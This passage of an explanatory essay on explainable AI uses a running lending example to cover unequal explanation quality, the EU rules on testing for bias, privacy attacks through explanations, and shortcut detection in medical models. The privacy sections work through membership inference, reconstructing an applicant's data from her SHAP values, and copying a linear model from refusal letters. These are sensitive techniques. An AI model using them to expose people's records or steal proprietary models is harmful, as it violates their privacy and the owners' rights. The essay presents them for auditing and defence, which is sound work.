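Explanations can also treat people unequally. Deck and colleagues cite work by Balagopalan and colleagues, and by Dai and colleagues, which argues that it is unfair in itself for explanations to be more faithful for some groups than for others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also reports evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities.

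Explanations can be less accurate for minority groups, partly because a simple model built to imitate a complex one will fit the largest group best. Suppose a lender explains a neural network with a simple formula that matches its decisions for 95% of 900 applicants from the majority and 75% of 100 from a minority. The formula matches 93% of decisions overall, but a quarter of the minority applicants would receive an explanation of a decision that the network did not make. The lender can detect this only by measuring how often the formula matches the network in each group separately.

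Even when explanations are perfectly faithful, the changes they show are needed for approval can be larger for some people than for others. Suppose two refused applicants each earn 1,000 euros a month and have missed no payments. One has lived at her address for three years and scores 16, so she needs another 1,400 euros a month to reach the 30 required for approval. The other has lived at his for nine years and scores 28, so he needs only another 200. Deck and colleagues describe research that compares how far different groups are from approval, because ordinary fairness measures count both applicants only as refusals.

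*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes a general standard. Among people who are alike in everything relevant to the decision, the explanations should not depend on the protected characteristic:

P(E(X) | relevant inputs, A = a) = P(E(X) | relevant inputs, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation and A is the protected characteristic. A model fails this standard if it approves two applicants who differ only in A but penalises one more heavily for her debts, even though their outcomes are equal. According to the survey, post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model meets the standard, because identifying what caused a model's behaviour requires causal assumptions as well as observation.

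Even if attributions were equal, some people might not be able to use them. The survey uses the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability to understand and act on explanations, and finds that no existing measure captures it. An applicant who reads Ana's letter in a third language may learn less from it than a native speaker, even though the letter is equally accurate for both.

### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

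The lender had to know who was born abroad to calculate a ratio of 0.72. It would need data on ethnic origin to test for discrimination on that basis, and applicants may have good reason to withhold it. EU data protection law puts information such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health into special categories, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. A lender that collects no such data protects its applicants' privacy but cannot easily find out whether it discriminates against some of them.

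The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, includes a new Article 4a meant to ease this conflict. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new article extends this to providers and deployers of AI systems in general. The reason given in the preamble is that deployers can cause bias through their own actions, and that systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that assess applications for public permits, can also exclude people.

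The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- it limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)
- it controls and documents who has access
- no other party receives or gains access to the data
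- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- it records why it needed the data

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. They recommended allowing this processing only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

Article 4a permits testing but does not require it:

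| | May use special-category data to test for bias | Must deal with bias under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes, under Article 10, from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Yes | Article 4a creates no duty |
| Provider or deployer of another AI system | Yes | Article 4a creates no duty |

Article 4a "does not create any obligation" for anyone except providers of high-risk systems to detect and correct bias. The software firm will therefore have to look for bias if its product falls under the high-risk rules. Ana's lender may check for bias among its own applicants but does not have to. The lender's own check matters because the firm's test data may not resemble the lender's applicants. But the lender has a reason to avoid testing, since a recorded ratio of 0.72 could help somebody sue it.

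The conditions may create practical problems for a lender that wants to test for bias. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give the data to an independent auditor. Deleting the data after correcting the bias protects applicants, but the lender may then have to collect new data to check whether the correction lasted.

The amount of sensitive data the lender needs depends on the size of the gap. If the rates were 65% and 90%, the lender could use 100 people per group to estimate the gap at roughly 14 to 36 percentage points, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. To reliably detect a difference between 85% and 90%, it would need about 700 people per group. The lender could start with a small sample and collect more only if the result was unclear, but it would then be most likely to miss small gaps.

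## What explanations reveal about personal data and models

A lender that collects sensitive data to test for bias has to keep those data confidential. It also has to explain its decisions, and every explanation reveals more than the decision alone. If the lender only tells Ana that it refused her, she learns that her score was too low. If it adds that she would have got the loan with an income of 3,700 euros, she also learns the exact income at which it starts approving applicants with her record.

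Explanations can also expose people other than Ana, because a trained model retains some information about the records in its training data. Training adjusts the model to fit those records, and a model with many adjustable numbers may fit them far better than it fits other people's. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) trained networks on hospital records. The networks were right about 98% of the patients in the training data but only 52% of other patients. Anyone who can see how such a network treats a record can make a good guess about whether the record was in the training data. The lender's formula has only three weights, so it retains very little about individual customers.

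*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three kinds of attack that use explanations:

- membership inference, which determines whether a person's record was in the training data
- model inversion, which reconstructs missing information about a person
- model extraction, which copies the model

### Working out who was in the training data

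Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a man's record was used also learns that he had cancer.

Shokri and colleagues assumed that an attacker already has somebody's record, submits it to the model and receives a feature attribution. The attacker then calculates how much the attributions φᵢ vary across the inputs:

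Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − mean of φ)²

Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, a small change to any input barely changes the model's output, so the attributions are all close to zero and their variance is low. The attacker therefore guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance of its attributions is below some threshold.

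The attack worked with derivative-based attributions on shopping records with 600 inputs and hospital stays with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on census data or diabetic patients' records, where the networks were almost as accurate for new people as for those in the training data. It also failed against LIME. Shokri and colleagues suspected that this failure came from a defect in LIME, which tests a model on unrealistic cases and may therefore miss how closely the model has memorised real ones.

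LIME now looks less safe. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, used the simple formula that LIME fits around a record to estimate how far the record is from the decision boundary:

d = |e · x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

Here x is the record, e and b are the weights and constant in LIME's formula, and 0.5 is the probability at which the prediction changes. For a counterfactual, the attacker simply measures the distance between the record and its altered version. The attacker needs about 30 to 60 records of known membership to set a threshold, and after that only one explanation per person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

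| Data | LIME | Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals | Counterfactuals from a random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Locations | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| Hospital stays | 64% | 76% | 82% |
| Census | Close to guessing | 49% | 49% |

These rates depend heavily on how well the model generalises. When Hamdache and colleagues attacked a purchase model that performed better on new people, the distances for members and non-members were nearly indistinguishable.

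Some of this leakage doesn't require an explanation. An attacker who knows the right answers can guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model predicts its answer correctly. Against Shokri and colleagues' hospital network, this guess would be correct for 98% of records in the training data and 48% of those outside it, an average of 73%. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, therefore recommends measuring how much an attack improves when the attacker gets explanations and nothing else changes. It reports that in *Explanations Leak* (2026), adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of an attack on a model of brain recordings from 58% to 77%. In another study it reviews, a new attack on image models beat older ones even without explanations, so explanations were responsible for only part of its success.

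The closest experiment to Ana's case used data on home equity loans with 23 inputs. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) gave the attacker one counterfactual per person. They assumed that the attacker knew how the lender had trained its model and could train similar ones for comparison. The best attack identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With 5,000 people in the training data and 5,000 outside it, that would be about 257 correct identifications and 50 mistakes, so about 84% of those flagged would have been in the data. On census and diabetes data, no attack identified more than 1.6% of the people in the training data at the same error rate, little better than the 1% expected from guessing.

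### Explanations that contain personal data

Some explanations disclose records directly. The lender could show Ana the past customers who most influenced its model's prediction about her. One way to measure a customer's influence is to train the model again without that customer and see how much its error on Ana's case changes:

Influence = error without the customer − error with the customer

A training record often has a large influence on the model's prediction for that record. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on about 2,000 records each, requested an explanation for every training record, and checked whether the record was among the five that most influenced its own prediction. This was true of 21% of the census records, 24% of the dog and fish photographs, and 63% of the hospital records. An attacker who sees a record in its own explanation can be certain that it was in the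 training data.

They also designed an attack that reconstructs the training data by searching for cases where the records already found have no influence, so the explanation must show new ones. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, each as the 2,048 numbers that represented it, but only 4 to 5% of the census and hospital records.

Some groups were much more exposed than others:

| Group | Share of data | Records that appeared in their own explanation |
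|---|---|---|
| All hospital patients | 100% | 63% |
| Patients under 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70% |
| African American patients | 19% | 66% |
| White patients | 75% | 62% |
| Everyone in the census data | 100% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 16% |
| People under 20 | 5% | 1% |

Shokri and colleagues conclude that minorities are at high risk, but their results are mixed. Unusual records tend to have more influence, which may explain why every young child's record appeared. However, a sample of 2,000 would contain only about four such children. People under 20 were well protected in the census data because almost none of them had high incomes, so the model could predict their income without relying on any one record.

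An explanation can also reveal the data of the person who receives it. Suppose somebody intercepts an email containing only Ana's SHAP values of −5, −9 and −4, and knows the lender's weights and averages. Reversing the calculation gives her data:

- income: 3.5 + (−5 / 10) = 3, or 3,000 euros a month
- missed payments: 0.4 + (−9 / −15) = 1
- years at address: 6 + (−4 / 2) = 4

Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that this works for any linear model with exact Shapley values. Luo and colleagues attacked complex models on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They submitted their own data to learn how inputs related to explanations, then used that relationship to estimate other people's inputs from the corresponding explanations.

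Explanations can even expose personal characteristics that the model doesn't use. Duddu and Boutet, also cited in the review, removed race and sex from the data and still inferred both from the explanations. Other inputs acted as proxies for them, as years at address does for birthplace.

### Copying a model from its explanations

Suppose a competitor of the lender collects two refusal letters. Ana's letter gives two changes, either of which alone would bring her score to exactly 30: an income of 3,700 euros or 7.5 years at her address. Her third option, no missed payment, would give her 38 points, so it is not on the boundary. The other letter went to a man who earns 2,000 euros, has missed no payments and has lived at his address for four years. He learns that he needed an income of 2,200 euros.

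The competitor now has three points on the approval boundary, written as income in thousand euros, missed payments and years at address: (3.7, 1, 4), (3, 1, 7.5) and (2.2, 0, 4). If it knows that the lender uses a linear formula with weights a, b and c and a pass mark t, it can write

3.7a + b + 4c = t

3a + b + 7.5c = t

2.2a + 4c = t

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.7a = 3.5c, so a = 5c. Subtracting the third from the first gives b = −1.5a. If the competitor sets a to 10, it gets b = −15, c = 2 and t = 30, which is the lender's entire formula. If it sets a to 20, the other numbers double too, but the formula still makes the same decisions. For a linear model with n inputs, n suitable boundary points are enough to recover a formula that makes the same decisions.

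Derivatives reveal even more. For the lender's formula, they are the weights themselves, so a single explanation reveals them. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that derivatives also make neural networks much easier to copy. A copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy when the queries returned derivatives, and 1,000 when they returned only labels. For larger image networks, derivatives reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold.

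In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used counterfactuals to train a copy of a model that predicted income from census data. According to Oksuz and colleagues' review, the copy agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only the separate distribution of each input. Providing several different counterfactuals per person made copying easier, though it also gives people more useful advice. More recent attacks have recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals.

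Copying a model mainly harms the company, whose formula may be a trade secret. It can also harm individuals if the model has memorised their data, because an attacker can test the copy as often as they like without anyone noticing. Some of the arguments for transparency support publishing the lender's formula. If the lender did so, nobody would need to copy it, and because it has only three weights, it would pose little risk to anyone in the training data.

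### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. A procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is close to zero, changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result, so nobody can learn much about that person from the result. Organisations usually achieve this by adding random noise.

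Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, if a procedure for generating recourse satisfies this definition, no attacker's average success rate on members and non-members can exceed

1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2

This gives a limit of 55% when ε is 0.1 and 82% when it is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.98%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may fall well short of that limit.

Ana's attribution of −5 for income shows what noise does to an explanation, because it depends on the average applicant's income and therefore on other people's data. Suppose the formula is public and the lender wants to protect only the incomes behind the average. It counts any income above 10,000 euros as 10,000. In a group of 100 applicants, changing one person's income can then move the average by at most 100 euros, and Ana's attribution by at most 1 point. A standard method adds noise whose average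 size is this maximum effect divided by ε:

| Applicants behind the average | Maximum effect of one person | Average noise if ε = 1 | Average noise if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 1 point | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |

With 100 applicants and ε = 0.1, the noise would make Ana's attribution positive about 30% of the time, and in those cases the lender would tell her that her income had counted in her favour. She would also get a different answer each time she asked, a problem that *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) raises. Averaging many answers would remove the noise, so the lender would have to calculate the attribution once and give her the same number each time.

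How much the noise distorts explanations depends on where an organisation adds it. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) compared two options at ε = 1.2. Adding noise to the explanations preserved 80% of the ten most important inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original order. Adding it to the model preserved 70%, with a correlation of 0.76, and made the model's predictions worse. Even the better option could be a problem for a lender that has to give people the real reasons for a decision, since two of the ten inputs would be wrong.

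Developers can also add noise during training, which protects the training data in every explanation they later calculate from the model alone. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) found that explanations of models trained this way were largely uncorrelated with explanations of ordinary models. The explanations may still have been faithful, because training with noise produces a different model, which may rely on different inputs. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites research that found a severe loss of faithfulness across many types of model and data. Baker and Xiang, by contrast, cited studies in which explanations of privately trained models remained meaningful.

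Noise sometimes accounts for only a small part of the damage that privacy protection does to explanations. *Where Privacy Belongs* (2026) studied counterfactuals for models of networks, such as links between people or documents. For cases near the decision boundary, limiting the search to changes chosen from public information reduced the share of valid counterfactuals by 40 percentage points, while the noise reduced it by 2. However, the privacy parameter ε was 8, which requires very little noise.

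Adding noise can reduce accuracy more for small groups. In the example above, noise is 100 times larger for an average based on 100 people than for one based on 10,000. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, found that their private explanations were less accurate, or used more of the privacy allowance, where data were sparse, as they often are for underrepresented groups. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) measured the effect on models instead of explanations. In the COMPAS data, the model became up to 49% less useful for one underrepresented group. At ε = 5, that group's privacy was also less well protected than that of the other groups under all five fairness methods tested.

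### Other defences

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tried a less demanding approach that has no mathematical guarantee. They first tested whether an attacker could identify a model's training images using only its explanations, across 15 explanation methods for image models. In the worst case, a model that recognised traffic signs, the attack identified 44% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. They reported the most successful of 20 runs, so a typical attack would do less well. They then changed the methods' settings or, for methods without settings, capped extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and added noise. These changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while reducing usefulness by at most 3.3% on average.

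This defence probably makes explanations less useful than Ben Hmida and colleagues found, because they measured usefulness by stability, and a stable explanation can be unfaithful to the model. A lender that adopted the defence would need to test separately whether the altered explanations still matched the model.

Query limits slow down attackers who need thousands of explanations. They do little against an attack that needs only one explanation per person, and they can't stop a competitor from copying a linear formula from two letters. An attacker can also spread queries across many accounts.

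Coarser explanations reveal less, but they are also less useful. Suppose the lender rounds incomes up to the next 500 euros and years up to the next whole number. Its letters would then mention 4,000 euros, 8 years and 2,500 euros instead of 3,700 euros, 7.5 years and 2,200 euros. The competitor would solve the same equations and get weights of 10, −15 and 2.5 and a pass mark of 35. Its copy would be close but no longer exact, and more letters would improve it. Ana would aim for an income 300 euros a month higher than she needs.

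Synthetic examples avoid showing real customers, but a generator trained to produce realistic people can create examples that closely resemble its training records. This may explain an odd result in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments. With most methods, a longer distance to the counterfactual suggested that a person was in the training data. With a method that used such a generator, a shorter distance suggested this instead. That method produced the 5.13% result on home equity loans. The lender should therefore check how close its synthetic examples are to real customers, or train the generator with differential privacy.

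None of this protects Ana if somebody steals an accurate explanation of her own case. As Oksuz and colleagues point out, training with differential privacy protects the people in the training data, and her record may not be in it. The lender should restrict access to stored explanations, encrypt them and delete them when it no longer needs them, as it would with her application.

### How serious is the risk?

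The evidence comes from researchers' experiments. Attacks succeeded most often in conditions that favoured the attacker, where networks had memorised their training data and had hundreds or thousands of inputs and often 100 possible outputs. Lending models usually have fewer inputs and two outputs. Three separate studies found that attacks on models of census data were about as accurate as guessing. The home equity results show that a lending model can still leak personal data, but only for a small share of people.

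The attacker also needs the victim's full record and an explanation of it. Ana's lender sends explanations only to applicants, so an attacker would have to apply in the victim's name. An online service that explains any record a customer submits is much more exposed. Turning off the explanations would not make the service safe, because an attacker who can query the model can run LIME without the provider's help.

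For Ana's lender, the greatest risks are probably showing applicants real customers' records and storing explanations carelessly. For a hospital that offers a large neural network as an online service, membership inference is a serious risk. The hospital should test its own model for this by attacking it before release, with and without explanations, and report the results for small groups separately.

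### Using explanations to protect privacy

Explanations can also expose misuse of personal data. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that receives applicants' bank transactions. If attributions show that payments to pharmacies lower applicants' scores, the lender's privacy officer can ask whether it is lawful to use what may be health information. If they show that an input hardly matters, the officer can test the model without it, and the lender can stop collecting that data if the predictions are just as good.

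However, a low attribution doesn't prove that a model ignores an input, and the lender may be violating people's privacy merely by holding their transactions. A list of the model's inputs is a more reliable way to find out what data the lender collects, though attributions are more useful for finding out what the model does with that data.

The attacks can also serve as tests. Developers can use Duddu and Boutet's attack to check for proxies, much as they would use the Equal Treatment Inspector, and data owners can use membership inference to check whether a company trained a model on their data without permission. For an individual, the result would usually be a reason to ask questions rather than proof, since even the most confident guesses in the home equity experiment would be wrong about one time in six.

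## Finding dangerous faults in a system

Developers also use explanations to look for faults that could injure people. One common fault is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that appears alongside the right answer in its training data but has no causal connection to it. Ribeiro and colleagues produced a shortcut deliberately when they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Medical models have learned shortcuts by accident. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network that detected pneumonia from the markers that hospitals put on their X-rays. This worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

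Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 X-rays, half of them from pneumonia patients. One hospital supplied 450 of the 500 pneumonia images and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. A model that relies only on this hospital's marker classifies 900 images correctly, and it will do equally well on new images collected in the same way. But it is wrong about the 50 healthy patients from this hospital and the 50 pneumonia patients from elsewhere, and at a hospital with different markers its predictions are no better than guesses.

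### How developers trace a shortcut

In 2020, several research groups reported that their models could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way and investigated what they had learned. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources would therefore give away the diagnosis. The investigation had five steps:

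1. Test the models on data from elsewhere. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance.
2. Rule out other causes. Simpler models did no better, and the loss remained when only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.
3. Compute saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers that show which side of the body is which, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image.
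4. Train another network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and the reverse. It altered the lungs, as it should have, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The models reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.
5. Edit one suspicious detail at a time and measure how the output changes.

The saliency maps in step 3 came from a method called Expected Gradients, which gives pixel i the attribution

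φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here x is the X-ray and x′ is a comparison image. The software measures the derivative at points on the line between x and each of many comparison images, and the formula averages over all these points and images. The derivatives of the lender's formula are constant, so this method would return Ana's SHAP values.

Step 5 provided the strongest evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Separately, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones. To check that the edits themselves were not confusing the model, they also made 1,000 random edits of the same size. Converted from the logarithms they reported, the results were:

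| Edit | Effect on the model's odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use such models. But the test in step 1 revealed the problem, and the saliency maps only suggested where to look for its cause. A better argument for their conclusion is that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both sets of X-rays. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. It would fail wherever the proportions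 were different.

Developers can also check the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that each recognise one kind of shortcut, and tested whether they could tell positive from negative X-rays. Image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can detect only shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

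### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) report in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations have much the same limitation. Working with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background), adding each to the training images of one class. To test whether a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to other images. They counted the model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images into the associated class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

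They then tried three types of explanation: feature attributions, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and concept activation, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user chooses, such as "tag". For attributions, they measured how similar two maps were. Unrelated images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is very similar. These are the results for one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, on the hand X-rays:

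| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map showing only the tag | 0.67 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and a map showing only the tag | 0.46 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.35 |

A developer who suspected the tag and examined tagged images would probably see the problem. But the sound model's map also highlighted the tag to some extent, so the developer might reject a sound model too. The last row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not detect the problem from the maps. The low similarity means that the two models' maps differed, but she would normally have only one model, and nothing in its map would point to a tag that isn't in the image. None of the attribution methods reliably exposed the blurred background,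 and concept activation missed it even when the researchers tested for blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
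|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the maps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 for the faulty model but not for the sound one. However, a rating of 3 is neutral, and a neutral reviewer might not stop a release.

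*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compared explanations of models that had learned a shortcut with explanations of models that hadn't. Success would show that explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a developer without a shortcut-free model for comparison could still miss it.

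*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that networks can exploit cues in medical images that are not obvious to people, and that a patient's sex, age or race can act as an unintended predictor. A saliency map could therefore highlight the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, while the network was using a cue there that the radiologist could not see. *RoentMod* (2025) reports that experts must review large sets of saliency maps by hand to find such shortcuts, and proposes testing models with artificially edited chest X-rays instead.

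Software can do part of this search. Spectral Relevance Analysis computes attribution maps for many images and groups similar maps, so a group of horse photographs whose maps all highlight a copyright tag would stand out. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews such methods, which look for unusual explanations or unusual patterns inside the model, and demonstrates a framework for finding and correcting shortcuts on four medical tasks.

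Delzer and Bender tested explanation-based tools for finding and correcting shortcuts under conditions common in medicine, with little data and very few images that break the shortcut's pattern. Spectral Relevance Analysis worked poorly when the features were complex or the pattern-breaking images were very rare. Explanations were more useful for repairing models, where correction methods based on them generally did better than the alternatives. The most consistent method generated counterfactual images and added them to the training data. The other methods tested need labels that show which images contain the shortcut, so somebody has to find it first. Developers also had too few pattern-breaking images to choose reliably between versions of a corrected model.

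### Judging a system by its results

Instead of asking how a system works, developers can test whether it works. Alex London, the philosopher whose view Lazar disputes, defends this approach for medicine. His argument is roughly this:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that careful trials have shown to work, even if nobody can explain why they work.
2. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, so a plausible explanation is often weaker evidence than a good trial.
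3. An opaque diagnostic system that has passed such tests is in the same position as an unexplained treatment.
4. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it costs some patients their health.
5. Therefore, hospitals should judge a system by its tested accuracy at a specific task, and should not require every system to be explainable.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed they were wrong.

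The hardest case for this argument is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care most. He is right, but somebody has to notice the mistake. An interpretable model would have shown the problem beforehand. A test of accuracy on past records would have favoured the network, and a trial that used it to decide who went to intensive care might have revealed the problem only after patients with asthma had come to harm.

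Ghassemi and colleagues criticised explanations in health care more directly in 2021. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people understand a system's general behaviour, but not that explanations help with decisions about individual patients. A doctor often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for the patient in front of her, so she falls back on intuition.

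Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the network recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. In a table of health records, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether blood glucose ought to matter. This only partly solves the problem, because a prediction can be wrong even when the reason given for it is sensible. Heatmaps also do poorly at the more basic task of locating disease. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which they did this less well than radiologists on chest X-rays, although some clinics already use them for quality assurance.

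### Evidence from a trial, and what it leaves out

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that evidence about a model can be strong without any explanation of its reasoning. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

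| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The system also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The difference in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the result met the standard the researchers had set beforehand for accepting the new method, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The marks showed radiologists where to look but not why the system found something suspicious, and the trial did not separately measure whether the marks helped.

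Even a trial of this size cannot rule out rare failures. If a failure never occurs in n independent cases, the highest rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

About 53,000 women had AI-supported screening. A failure that never occurred among them could still affect one woman in 17,700, or 57 in a national programme that screens a million. If only 500 of the women had been screened on one type of scanner, a failure specific to that scanner could affect one in 167 women screened on it, even if it never appeared in the trial.

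Conditions also change after a trial ends. A hospital may buy new scanners or begin to serve a different population. Cinà and colleagues point out that clinical trials often have unrepresentative participants, become outdated quickly, and take a lot of time and money. They suggest using explanations to supplement trials, not replace them. Explanations could be used to reject clinically implausible models before a trial starts and to identify which characteristics should be balanced across its groups.

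London already allows for some of this, since he recommends testing on data from varied settings, limiting each system to the task for which it was tested, and continuing to check its accuracy in use. Monitoring can detect a changed scanner, but only after the errors begin. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem where it threatens a model's ability to work in new settings or makes it harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". That charge applies only if the interpretable system is less accurate, which Rudin argues developers should test rather than assume.

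### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. They divide this overall claim into narrower ones and give the evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which claims lack support.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) treats XAI as one contribution to assurance, meaning justified confidence in a system. In conventional safety-critical software, engineers define the safety requirements and check at each stage of development that the system meets them. Machine learning developers instead train a model, measure its errors and adjust it repeatedly. McDermid and colleagues found that the standards of the time gave no basis for assuring the resulting model.

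XAI describes what a model does but cannot justify it. For example, the developers of a self-driving car may accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer pedestrians. An explanation can show the consequences of that choice, but the developers have to defend it. They must also be able to explain why they chose their training data, for instance by showing that it covers every type of road junction in the country.

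A hospital that wants to use a chest X-ray model might combine the evidence like this:

| Claim | Evidence from tests and records | Contribution of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The training data resemble our patients | Comparison of ages, diagnoses and scanners | None from XAI; developers give reasons for their choice of data |
| The model does not rely on markers or positioning | Results when testers edit these details | Saliency maps suggest which details to edit |
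| The model improves diagnosis here | A trial against current practice | None needed |
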